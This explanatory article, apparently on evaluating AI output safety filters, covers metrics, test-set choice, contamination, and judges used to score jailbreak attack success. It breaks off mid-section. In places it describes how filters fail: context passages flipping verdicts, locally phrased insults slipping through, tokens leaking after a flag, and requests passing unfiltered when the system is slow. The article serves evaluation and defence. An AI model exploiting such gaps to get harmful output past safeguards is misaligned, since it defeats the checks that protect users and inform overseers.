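# How to Evaluate Claims That Output Safety Filters Improve Safety and Trust

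## What an output safety filter does and what claims about it assert

An output safety filter reads a language model's reply and blocks, replaces or flags it if it breaks a content policy, such as a rule against harassment or instructions for making weapons. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have all publicly described such filters or filter models. Papers and product pages often claim that a filter makes a system safer, and sometimes that it makes people trust the system more. The evidence for these claims ranges from scores on a set of labelled texts to counts from live traffic, and it is hard to judge largely because similar-looking numbers can measure different things.

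### From reply to block

The base model is the language model whose replies the filter checks. After the base model writes a reply, the filter scores it, usually between 0 and 1. A higher score means the reply is more likely to break the policy. If the score exceeds a threshold the operator chose beforehand, the user gets a stock sentence instead of the reply. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such "guardrails", gives the example "Sorry, I cannot assist with that".

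Filters can produce the score in several ways. Many are language models that answer "safe" or "unsafe". Setting a threshold requires a numerical score, so the evaluation in *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of filters for local language contexts, uses the probability the model assigns to "unsafe" as its first token (a word or part of a word). OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) covers a slower design, gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads a written policy along with the text and reasons about whether the text violates the policy. This reasoning takes time and computing power, so for its internal version OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to select what to assess, and in some circumstances runs the check asynchronously, without delaying the reply.

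Google's filter computes a probability score and a severity score for each category of harm. In a sample from Google's *Safety and content filters*, the filter blocks a reply that scored 0.95 for probability of dangerous content and 0.43 for severity, and empties the field that held the text. Developers choose the thresholds for these categories, and the default for Gemini 2.5 and later models is "Off", according to Google's *Safety settings*.

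A filter can flag a reply after the user has already seen part of it, because chat assistants usually show text while the model is still writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for Anthropic's models that estimates at every token whether the whole reply will turn out harmful, and stops the stream when the estimate passes a threshold. The user keeps whatever appeared before that point. In one of the paper's tests, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged the reply. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a request completes without filtering if the filtering system is down or too slow.

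An input filter reads the user's prompt and can reject it before the base model writes anything. This saves computation, but the filter has to predict what the reply would have been. An output filter reads the actual reply, but a coded answer may look innocent without the question. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a later version that reads the prompt and reply together for that reason.

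Safety training changes the base model itself so that it declines certain requests on its own. Filters, as Google puts it, "don't directly influence the model's behavior". An output filter acts on what the base model writes, so Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model writes something harmful and the filter lets it through. To the user, a refusal may look much the same whichever one produced it. A low rate of unsafe output from a finished product is therefore weak evidence that its filter is effective, because the base model may have refused most of the harmful requests itself.

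### Four counts and five ratios

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000,000 replies a month and 0.5% of them are unsafe. A reply counts as unsafe if the evaluation's judge, which may be a person, a classifier or a language model, decides that it breaks the stated policy. The filter blocks 90% of the unsafe replies and 1% of the safe ones.

| | Blocked | Delivered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
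| Safe replies | 9,950 | 985,050 | 995,000 |

All the usual metrics are ratios of these counts:

- Prevalence = unsafe replies / all replies, before filtering = 5,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.5%
- Recall = unsafe replies blocked / all unsafe replies = 4,500 / 5,000 = 90%
- False positive rate = safe replies blocked / all safe replies = 9,950 / 995,000 = 1%
- Precision = unsafe replies blocked / all replies blocked = 4,500 / 14,450 ≈ 31%
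- F1 score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 46%

The filter wrongly blocks only 1% of safe replies, but because there are 199 safe replies for every unsafe one, more than two-thirds of the replies it blocks are safe.

Plain accuracy, the share of replies that the filter sorts correctly, does not show this. It is 99.0% here, and a filter that never blocked anything would score higher, at 99.5%. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in guardrails for agents, which are models that take actions as well as write. When most records were harmless, a guardrail could have fairly strong accuracy but poor recall of the risky ones. Precision can also make a filter look better than it is. A filter that blocked only the ten most blatantly harmful replies of the month would have a precision of 100% and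 a recall of 0.2%. For this reason, *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark that also covers guardrail models, pairs the two measures.

Recall and false positive rate both depend on the threshold. Raising it blocks fewer safe replies but lets more unsafe ones through, so a recall figure means little without the false positive rate at the same setting. Some researchers fix the refusal rate and accept whatever recall results. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) set thresholds so that a filter refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. Others fix the recall. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) chose thresholds that flagged 80% of the attacks in its training data. One of its detectors caught only 68% of the attacks in new test data, so a threshold that meets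 a target on one dataset may miss it on another.

A filter's flag rate is the share of all traffic it flags. The final system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of live traffic in a trial that blocked nothing. In the running example, that rate would mean 500 blocks a month, so the filter could catch at most a tenth of the 5,000 unsafe replies. A rate this low is attractive for a policy on chemical or biological weapons, where violations are presumably far rarer, but it would be a sign of failure for a policy that replies break more often.

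### Why precision depends on prevalence

Write p for prevalence, R for recall and F for the false positive rate. Abbasi and colleagues give the general formula:

precision = p × R / (p × R + (1 − p) × F)

It is easier to use as odds. The ratio of right blocks to wrong ones equals the odds that a reply is unsafe, p / (1 − p), multiplied by R / F, which is 90 for the example filter. At a prevalence of 0.5% the odds are 1 to 199, so the filter makes 90 right blocks for every 199 wrong ones, and 31% of its blocks are right. The table applies the same filter to a million replies at different prevalences.

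| Prevalence | Unsafe replies blocked | Safe replies blocked | Precision | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (half the test set unsafe) | 450,000 | 5,000 | 99% | 94% |
| 0.5% | 4,500 | 9,950 | 31% | 46% |
| 0.05% | 450 | 9,995 | 4% | 8% |

The filter is the same in every row. A paper could accurately report 99% precision for it on a test set where half the outputs are unsafe, yet an operator who installed it could find that 96 of every 100 blocks were wrong.

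Test sets with roughly that mix are common in neighbouring fields. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of agent detectors and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. None of the evaluations varied that share. One of their own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it scored a random attack above a random harmless session 88% of the time. At an attack rate of 2%, its precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for each true one. Tools that look for invented citations have the same problem. In *HALLMARK* (2026), about 24 of every 25 entries that GPT-5.1 flagged would be false alarms if 2% of citations were bad.

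A balanced test set can still show which of two filters will have the higher precision, but not how high that precision will be in use. The filter with the higher R / F has the higher precision at any prevalence, because R / F does not depend on prevalence. *HALLMARK* makes this point about rankings.

The 0.5% rate of unsafe replies in the running example is probably too high for many policies. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.05% contain indicators of suicidal thinking or intent. Only some of these messages will draw an unsafe reply. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tracked 19 kinds of undesired behaviour in OpenAI's deployed models with the company's safeguards running, and found rates that spanned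 four orders of magnitude.

The formula assumes that R and F don't change with prevalence, but F in particular depends on which safe replies the filter checks. Abbasi and colleagues held the attack rate at 2% and changed only the harmless sessions. Precision was 0.117 when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 0.039 when all were "hard negatives", harmless cases that are difficult to tell from attacks. Projecting precision therefore requires a description of the safe traffic as well as a prevalence.

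### Four claims and their estimands

An estimand is the quantity a measurement is meant to estimate. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues use one symbol for the estimand, how often a model misbehaves in public use, and another for the estimate, how often it misbehaves in a simulation before release. This distinction let them check one against the other. Among behaviours whose frequency changed substantially, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. A set of difficult prompts that earlier models had failed on predicted it in 7 of 13, about the rate expected by chance. OpenAI warns that error rates on its own hard tests do not represent average traffic, and repeated the warning in 2026 for its voice model GPT-Live.

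At least four claims travel under the phrase "the filter improves safety and trust", and each has its own estimand.

| Claim | Estimand |
|---|---|
| The classifier labels a test set well | Recall and false positive rate on the kind of text that the set represents, by the judge's criterion |
| The system delivers fewer unsafe outputs | Unsafe replies that would reach users without the filter, minus those that reach the same users with it |
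| Fewer people come to harm | People harmed without the filter, minus people harmed with it, including by wrong blocks |
| Users trust the system more | Users' trust in the system with the filter, minus their trust in it without |

OpenAI makes only the labelling claim when it reports F1 scores for gpt-oss-safeguard of about 83% on a moderation dataset from 2022 and 79% to 80% on ToxicChat, a benchmark of user queries to a chatbot. To reduce unsafe outputs, the filter must also be switched on, act in time, and recognise the unsafe replies that this particular base model produces. Those replies are a selected group, because safety training has already removed many of the obvious ones. If recall on the remaining replies were 40% instead of 90%, the example system would deliver 3,000 unsafe replies a month instead of 500, and the published score would not change.

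Zhao and colleagues tested a related kind of guardrail. They had a model predict the consequences of an agent's next action and used the prediction to block risky steps. With GPT-5.6-Terra as the agent, blocking raised a safety score on digital office work from 72.5 to 78.3, but the share of simulated household tasks that the agent completed with confirmed safety fell from 27.5% to 26.0%. Some safety gains remained even when the researchers deliberately corrupted the predictions. Evidently a guardrail can help for reasons unrelated to the accuracy of its warnings, and accurate warnings don't guarantee a benefit. Blocking a chat reply is simpler than redirecting an agent, so the gap between accuracy and benefit may be narrower for output filters, but evaluators still need to measure it.

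When a filter reduces unsafe outputs, the harm that results from them may not fall by the same amount. Sharma and colleagues report that a system with their classifiers refused over 95% of held-out attack attempts, against 14% without them, which is a fair comparison if the attacks, target questions and judge are the same on both sides. But by their own account, a novice using a chatbot to build a weapon would need reliable, specific and correct answers to the great majority of the questions that come up. A filter could therefore stop nine in ten scattered violations and barely reduce the danger, if one technique still got past it on every question. It could also remove most of the danger while letting through many trivial violations. Wrongly blocked replies can cause harm too, since some of 9,950 safe replies withheld in a month may have contained medical or crisis information that a person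 needed. OpenAI reports 65% to 80% fewer replies that fall short of its desired behaviour in sensitive conversations, but this figure counts replies, and what happened to the people in those conversations has to be measured separately.

Less harm does not necessarily bring more trust either, where trust means believing that the system can be relied on when something is at stake. Users see the filter's refusals but not the harm it prevents, and in the running example 9,950 of the 14,450 blocks fall on replies that were fine. Sharma and colleagues want false positives kept low to avoid frustrating legitimate users, and *TWGuard* reports the false positive rate because wrong blocks made the product worse to use in deployment. Both are reasonable grounds for expecting a filter to reduce trust somewhat, though frustration is not itself a measure of trust. Announcing that a product now has a safety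 filter might also raise trust that day, whether or not the filter catches anything, and users who then stop checking the replies would be more exposed to the unsafe ones that still get through.

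## Choosing the examples a filter is tested on

A filter's recall and false positive rate on a labelled test set hold for text similar to that set. If the figures are supposed to describe how the filter will perform in a product, the set has to resemble the product's output.

### What a sufficient set contains

An output filter classifies replies, so its test set should contain replies. Many published tests use only prompts, and a prompt's label is a poor substitute for a label on the reply. For example, a request for bomb-making instructions is harmful, but a well-trained model's refusal is safe, so blocking it is an error. Ideally, the replies come from the model the filter will guard, since that model's safety training affects which unsafe replies it still gives.

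The unsafe replies have to cover every policy category for which the developer claims protection, and random sampling won't supply enough of them. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, found self-harm content in 0.04% of sampled user prompts to OpenAI's models and threatening hate in 0.017%. At those rates, 10,000 random prompts would contain about four cases of self-harm content and two of threatening hate. For their training data, the researchers used their current classifier to select texts with high or uncertain scores, which raised the yield at least tenfold in every category. They also kept some randomly sampled texts. Test sets need a random portion too, because a search guided by a classifier will tend to miss violations that the classifier scores as clearly safe.

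Evaluators should test a filter on two kinds of safe reply and report the results separately. Ordinary replies, in roughly the proportions of real traffic, give the false positive rate that users will experience. Safe replies that look unsafe, such as an explanation of how to kill a Python process (stop a program), show whether the filter reacts to meaning or to vocabulary. For a filter against chemical weapons, these would include plain chemistry answers. A test without them can make a filter look much better than it is. *TWGuard* reports a false positive rate of 0.2% for its filter, but automatic scorers had already rated the safe prompts in its data low in toxicity.

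The test set should match the languages, subjects and lengths of text that the filter will process in use, and the developer should never have trained the filter on any of it.

### What the common public sets offer

Five public sets turn up again and again in papers on filters.

For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 real messages that people sent to a demonstration of the chatbot Vicuna over two weeks in spring 2023, and labeled 7.1% of them toxic. The labels apply only to the users' messages, so a polite refusal to a toxic message is still paired with the label "toxic". The set therefore can't measure an output filter unless someone labels the replies separately.

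For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had a small model, Alpaca-7B, answer questions that people had written to draw out harmful replies. Crowdworkers judged each question and answer as a pair, under 14 categories of harm. The dataset's often-quoted size of 333,963 counts each pair once per annotator, and there are 99,734 distinct pairs. In the larger release, 55% of the labels are "unsafe".

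The OpenAI moderation set, which Markov and colleagues released, contains web text and model-written text labelled under OpenAI's policy. Each item is a single passage with no user question attached.

WildGuardMix comes closer to what testing an output filter requires. For *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) generated harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes, then told a range of models either to comply or to refuse. The test set has 1,725 prompt-reply pairs, each labelled by three people. Aegis 2.0 has 34,248 items, about half of them prompt-reply pairs. For *AEGIS2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) generated the replies with an early Mistral model and found on inspection that it had complied with many harmful requests. Because refusals were so scarce, they had another model write 5,200.

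| Set | Labelled model replies | Ordinary traffic | Safe look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | No, the labels judge user messages | Yes, from 2023 | Only where they occur by chance |
| BeaverTails | Yes, from one small model | No | Safe answers to provocative questions |
| OpenAI moderation set | Some model-written passages | No | Some, such as quoted hate speech |
| WildGuardMix (test part) | Yes, written to order | No | Yes, by design |
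| Aegis 2.0 | Yes, partly written to order | No | Mainly refusals of harmful requests |

None of the five datasets includes labelled, ordinary replies from an assistant in daily use, which an operator needs to estimate how often a filter wrongly blocks replies. They also cover harm categories unevenly. Ghosh and colleagues point out that WildGuardMix has little on child sexual abuse or on suicide and self-harm, and ToxicChat has no harm categories. Almost all the examples are in English, and most are short, with replies in the smaller release of BeaverTails averaging 61 words.

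The datasets also overlap. BeaverTails, Aegis 2.0 and the training part of WildGuardMix all take prompts from data that Anthropic published in 2022. A developer who trains a filter on one and tests it on another may unknowingly reuse the same prompts.

### Averages over different policies

Papers often report a filter's F1 scores on several of these sets and then average them. Ghosh and colleagues do this with three sets to show that their filter performs on par with WildGuard, which Rao's team trained. The average is hard to interpret, mainly because each set is based on a different policy. The risks in Aegis 2.0 include profanity, malware and unauthorised advice. OpenAI's 2022 policy had five main categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment). A filter that followed the OpenAI policy perfectly would have poor recall on Aegis 2.0 because it would let through much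 of the content labelled unsafe there.

Markov and colleagues saw the effect when they compared OpenAI's classifier with Perspective, Google's service for moderating comments. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds. On violence in OpenAI's own set, OpenAI's classifier scored 0.74 and Perspective scored 0.52. On toxicity in a set from Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, Perspective scored higher, with 0.98 to OpenAI's 0.93. An average of such results depends mostly on how many of the sets follow each developer's policy.

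Differences in prevalence also distort the average. A filter with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% on every set would have an F1 of about 70% on a set with ToxicChat's share of unsafe items and 93% on one with BeaverTails's share. The mean, 82%, is far from both scores and would change if the evaluator added a third set. It would be much more informative to report recall and false positive rate for each set and note which of the set's categories the filter's policy covers.

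### Old items and new ones

A filter can also score well because its developer trained it on the test items or near copies of them, which researchers call contamination. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) tested ten openly available filters on 1,300 prompts from published collections and 145 prompts written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the published prompts correctly, more than any other filter, but only 33.8% of the new ones, a drop of 57.2 percentage points. Because there were so few new prompts, the score on them has a margin of error of about 8 points.

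Comparing accuracy on the two groups can mislead, because accuracy combines results on harmless and harmful prompts, and about 500 of the published prompts were harmless, against 10 of the new ones. The paper's counts by source don't quite add up, but its overall totals (935 harmful prompts and 510 harmless) reproduce its accuracy figures and allow a rough estimate of the share of harmful prompts each filter caught in each group. Qwen3Guard-8B caught about 90% of the harmful published prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones, so its drop in accuracy reflects a real drop in detection. Young reports a 26.2-point drop in accuracy for Llama-Guard-3-8B, one of Meta's filters, but it caught 21% to 22% of the harmful published prompts and 19% to 27% of the harmful new ones, which is no clear drop. Its accuracy fell because the new group contained hardly any harmless prompts for it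 to pass.

Qwen3Guard's drop in score suggests contamination, but Young says these results cannot prove it. The new prompts also differed in kind from the published ones. Forty-seven posed as research and 28 as corporate business, and in one example a supposed vendor's employee asks how to get into a database. A filter that had never seen a public test item might also miss a prompt like that. A cleaner test would check whether the score still fell on new prompts written in the same style as the published ones.

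Young also recommends ranking filters mainly by how little their scores drop on new prompts. That seems wrong, because the filter with the smallest drop, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B at 6.5 points, caught only half of all harmful prompts and misjudged a third of the harmless ones. The better measure is the score on unseen items, reported separately for harmful and harmless text.

Testing a filter on unseen items may not be enough either if they come from the same sources as its training data. Mo, Wen and colleagues (*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, 2026) merged nine datasets, including all five above, and relabelled everything under one policy with 15 categories. They then trained a version of Qwen3Guard-8B on seven of the nine. Its F1 was 91.3% on held-back items from those seven, but 36.9% on ToxicChat and the OpenAI set, the two datasets they had left out.

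Some of that fall comes from prevalence. The published accuracy and F1 figures together imply that at most a quarter of the items from the two new sources were unsafe, compared with well over half of those from the other sources. But a version of Llama-Guard-3-8B with the same training scored 90.5% on the familiar sources and 66.1% on the new ones, so prevalence can't explain the whole fall. A random split of one dataset into training and test parts is therefore weak evidence of how a filter will perform on text from elsewhere. Any developer could easily improve the test by leaving whole sources out of the training data and testing on them.

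### Domains, documents and languages

A filter that works well in one subject area can be nearly useless in another. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, collected more than a thousand rules from over 150 published policies in eight domains. They had models with few safety restrictions write texts that break each rule, then had each text rewritten into a safe one on the same topic. They tested 19 filters on both sets of texts. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for four of the filters in some domains.

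| Filter | Social media messages | EU AI Act | Finance | Education | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 71.1 | 67.9 | 90.4 | 80.0 | 63.8 | 85.0 |
| WildGuard | 76.0 | 56.6 | 86.5 | 69.4 | 55.0 | 80.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1 | 5.3 | 58.5 | 33.5 | 39.0 | 83.5 |
| Azure Content Safety | 20.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 3.3 |

Policy mismatch probably accounts for many of the low scores. General-purpose filters aren't necessarily designed to flag practices that the EU AI Act restricts, so Llama Guard 4's score of 5.3% there doesn't mean that it applies its own policy badly. The distinction hardly matters to a bank or a school, since the filter would miss the violations either way. Averages also hide changes between versions. From the first Llama Guard to the fourth, the mean F1 on Kang and colleagues' Instagram items rose from 29% to 61%, but the score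 on hate speech fell from 78% to 73% between the third and fourth. The benchmark has gaps, because its items are machine-written and most of its policies come from Western institutions and global platforms.

A filter's verdict on a reply can change with the text around it. Many assistants look up documents and paste them into the prompt before the model answers, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, tested three versions of Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models as filters. They added five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful queries and collected 54,179 replies from eight models. Each filter judged every reply twice, once with the plain query and once with the query plus passages. A consistent filter would give the same verdict both times.

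On average, the verdict flipped in 8.4% of cases. Of 150 flips that the researchers labelled by hand, 64% replaced a right verdict with a wrong one. The rest were mostly corrections, so accuracy fell by less than the flip rate. When the same filters judged the queries alone, 10.9% of verdicts flipped, and 72% of those flips were for the worse. A single passage was enough to cause most of the effect. With harmless queries, most flips in the input test were improvements. She and colleagues therefore suspect that bland encyclopedia text pushes filters towards "safe", which would reduce wrong blocks but raise misses.

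Two details of the experiment matter when choosing test items. With eight or more passages, most queries no longer fit in Llama Guard 2's context window, so a test on short texts would not have revealed the limit. The filters' stability also depended on which model had written the replies. On replies from Google's Gemma 7B, two of the Llama Guards had their lowest flip rates, but gpt-oss-20B had its highest. This is a good reason to test a filter on replies from the base model it will be used with.

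The language of the examples matters at least as much. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGuard* (not the benchmark with nearly the same name), machine-translated the WildGuardMix test items to get 29,000 items in 17 languages, and kept the English labels. They also compared filters on other multilingual sets, where the drop in performance outside English varied widely. Llama Guard 3's F1 fell from 60.8% in English to 25.7% in other languages on XSafety, a set of short prompts, but only from 78.7% to 74.0% on a translated version of the OpenAI moderation set. A score on one multilingual set is therefore weak evidence that a filter "supports" a language.

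Another weakness of translated items is that they still describe an English speaker's world. *TWGuard* used 665 prompts based largely on what people in Taiwan had written online, 20% of them unsafe. Llama-Guard-3-8B caught 56% of the unsafe prompts. About 69% of those it missed followed a local habit of phrasing an insult or provocation as an innocent question, and others depended on slang that mixes Mandarin with Taiwanese Hokkien. Qwen3Guard made the opposite error in its strict mode, wrongly flagging 21 prompts, even though its developers had trained it on about 107,000 Mandarin prompts. Of the 21, 18 were about politics, including a request for a neutral statement in the voice of Taiwan's president.

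After further training on Taiwanese data, Llama-Guard-3-8B caught 94% of the unsafe test prompts. Those prompts came from the same pool as the training data, so the figure probably overstates how well the filter would do on Taiwanese text in general. The retrained filter's F1 was 96.5% on this test set but 64.5% on ToxicChat, though part of that gap comes from differences in policy and in the prevalence of unsafe prompts.

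### A public set and a sequestered one

Researchers have good reasons to use the public sets. They can compare filters on the same examples, and outsiders can check the items and correct wrong labels. A small team can also use these sets to identify a bad filter in an afternoon.

The defence holds for checking and for screening out failures, but it is weaker for comparison, which is what people mostly use the sets for. A ranking on public items is only useful if it carries over to other items, and in Young's test it did not. Qwen3Guard-8B ranked first on the published prompts but fifth of the nine listed filters on the new ones. Even the new ranking is doubtful, because 93% of the new prompts were harmful, so a filter that blocked everything would have ranked first. Public text can also be far from real traffic. When Markov and colleagues trained their classifier on public data alone, it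 scored 0.06 on self-harm in OpenAI's production data, again by area under the precision-recall curve. It scored 0.62 when they added synthetic examples and 60,000 labelled production examples to the training data.

A better arrangement is to use two test sets built to the same written specification, with the same policy, categories, languages and mix of safe and unsafe replies. One set is public, and the other is sequestered, meaning that someone other than the filter's developer keeps it and returns only total scores for each category. If the filter does about as well on both, contamination of the public set is unlikely to have inflated its score. If it does much worse on the sequestered set, there is good reason to suspect contamination, because the usual alternative explanation, a difference in the kind of item, no longer applies. Young's new prompts were not matched to the old ones in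 this way, so they could not show whether contamination had inflated the scores.

When test items are kept secret, outsiders can't inspect them, so the keeper should publish the specification, the counts per category and a sample, and release old items as new ones replace them. The keeper also has to limit how often a developer may submit, because a developer can use repeated scores to tune the filter to the hidden set without seeing it. If a filter runs only on its developer's servers, every test gives the developer the items, so the keeper needs either a steady supply of new ones or a binding promise from the developer not to keep them.

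Companies with live products have something close to a sequestered set in their own traffic. Markov and colleagues tested on both production and public data, but they could not share the production test set for privacy and legal reasons, so they reported their comparison with Perspective on public data. Readers therefore did not get comparable numbers for the data closest to actual use. A company that can't publish users' conversations for privacy reasons may still be able to publish its filter's recall and false positive rate on them, with a description of how it drew the sample, or let an outside auditor run the test.

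## Deciding which outputs are unsafe

A judge must decide which replies are unsafe before evaluators can calculate a filter's recall or false positive rate. A test set already includes these decisions as labels, but when evaluators compare a product with and without its filter, the base model writes new replies that a judge must then label. The judge's mistakes affect the result, and they can distort a comparison as easily as a single score.

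### People, classifiers and prompted models

Human judges read the reply, usually together with the user's request, and apply a written rule. They can consider context and explain their verdicts, but they are slow and expensive, and some replies call for knowledge they lack. A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to mark text as safe or unsafe. It is cheap and consistent, but it applies the policy implicit in its training data, which may differ from the evaluator's. Companies install many of these same classifiers as filters. Evaluators can also give a general-purpose language model the reply and instructions for judging it. They can then change the policy by rewriting the prompt, though a change in wording or an update to the model may change verdicts too.

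All three need a written criterion, fixed before labelling starts. Evaluators often struggle to decide whether to judge a reply by the model's compliance or by the reply's consequences. Suppose a model agrees to write malware but produces code that would not run. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automatic judges, counts that reply as harmful because its criterion is the model's willingness to comply. An evaluator who wants to estimate harm to people could reasonably count it as harmless.

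Several people should label the replies independently, without knowing which system wrote each one. For *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), three annotators each labelled 50 replies from each of three test environments, without seeing which model wrote them or how the automatic judge scored them. Blinding matters in a filter study because an annotator who knows the filter was on may expect safe replies. Annotators also need relevant knowledge. *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark in South Asian languages, used 18 people fluent in English and at least one Indic language to label 3,000 replies.

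### What agreement figures hide

Evaluators validate an automatic judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels on a sample. Percentage agreement is the simplest summary, but two judges who both call most replies unsafe will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *Reading Scene States* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, a majority vote of three annotators counted 40 of 50 replies as successful attempts to obtain harmful content. GPT-4o-mini, the automatic judge, counted 36. The majority vote and GPT-4o-mini agreed on 92% of the replies. At those rates, chance agreement would be 0.80 × 0.72 + 0.20 × 0.28, or about 63%, so kappa is 0.78.

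That is a good score, but the judge found a success rate of 72% where people found 80%. They disagreed on four replies, and the judge counted four fewer successes, so all four must have been harmful replies that it missed. The sample gives little evidence about the judge's false alarms because people labelled only ten replies as unsuccessful.

In *MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests chatbots acting as counsellors, a model's verdicts agreed with human labels 78% to 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. Chance alone would therefore have produced agreement of at least 64%. According to guidance on diagnostic tests from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, every measure of agreement, including kappa, changes with prevalence even if neither test does. It is more useful to report the judge's recall and false positive rate against human labels, with the counts behind them.

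The sample needs both replies the judge passed and replies it flagged. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used 100 of each. People disagreed with the judge on 14 of the 200, and 13 of those were unsafe replies it had passed. The paper concludes that its rates of harmful replies are "mild under-estimates", but whether the under-estimate is mild depends on how many replies the judge flags. If it flagged 5% of a system's replies and 13% of the rest were also unsafe, the true rate would be about 17%.

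### Eight judges on identical outputs

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) studied how researchers choose a judge and how much the choice matters. They reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output. Of these, 66 reported an attack success rate, the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judging model. Trained classifiers were used in 39 papers, prompted language models in 35, lists of refusal phrases in 14 and human annotation in 13, often in combination.

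The researchers then compared different judges on the same outputs. They used one attack to send 520 harmful requests to each of two Meta models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and ran eight judges from the reviewed papers on all 1,040 replies. Refusal-phrase matching counts an attack as successful if the reply contains no listed phrase, such as "I cannot". The HarmBench classifier comes from a public benchmark of harmful requests. The four prompted judges all use GPT-4o, with different instructions.

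| Judge | Success rate, Llama-2 | Success rate, Llama-3 | Kappa against human labels | Successes missed (of 48) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | | | |
| Refusal-phrase matching | 6.7% | 6.3% | .69 | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | .79 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | .65 | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | .21 | 35 | 45 |
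| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | .65 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | .76 | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | .71 | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | .81 | 9 | 8 |

The rates range from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight judges agreed on 928 of the replies, most of which they counted as failures. The 112 disputed replies included 39 of the 48 that humans labeled as successes, so the judges disagreed mainly on the cases that determine the result.

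Two judges disagreed on which model is weaker. Llama-2 is more vulnerable according to the HarmBench classifier (4.4% against 1.9%), while Llama-3 is more vulnerable according to OpenAI Moderation (7.7% against 3.5%). Only the OpenAI Moderation gap stays statistically significant after an adjustment for multiple tests, and the human labels show little difference between the models. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama-3, and 14 of those 16 were requests for misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation, which has no misinformation category, wrongly flagged 34 of Llama-3's replies. Phrase matching identified 32 of those as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. OpenAI Moderation received only the replies, not the requests, and evidently flagged them for their subject.

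Differences between judges can also come from how evaluators convert scores into verdicts. With one prompt, GPT-4o scores harm from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 and above gives a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only the maximum score, as some published work does, gives 1.3%.

The paper's first author assigned all the human labels, so the kappa values measure agreement with one person's reading of one criterion. Under that criterion, giving steps towards a severe harm such as building a weapon counts as unsafe even if the steps would fail, but fake news counts only if it could plausibly do damage. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that an annotator may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible, and they treat the labels as a reference point rather than the truth. Another annotator might well have changed the ranking of judges, but the finding that judges give different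 rates for identical replies doesn't depend on the labels.

### An audit of what one judge had flagged

*A Coin Flip for Safety* used far more human labels and reached a harsher conclusion, that judges perform only slightly better than chance in adversarial tests. The audit covers replies from four models to 100 harmful requests, using five prompting methods. The researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves and paid outside labellers for another 4,272. These add up to 6,642, the total given in the abstract, but the paper gives 6,442 elsewhere. It also swaps two percentages, reporting the 1,437 harmful replies as 78% of the set and the 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. The counts show that only 22% of the replies were harmful.

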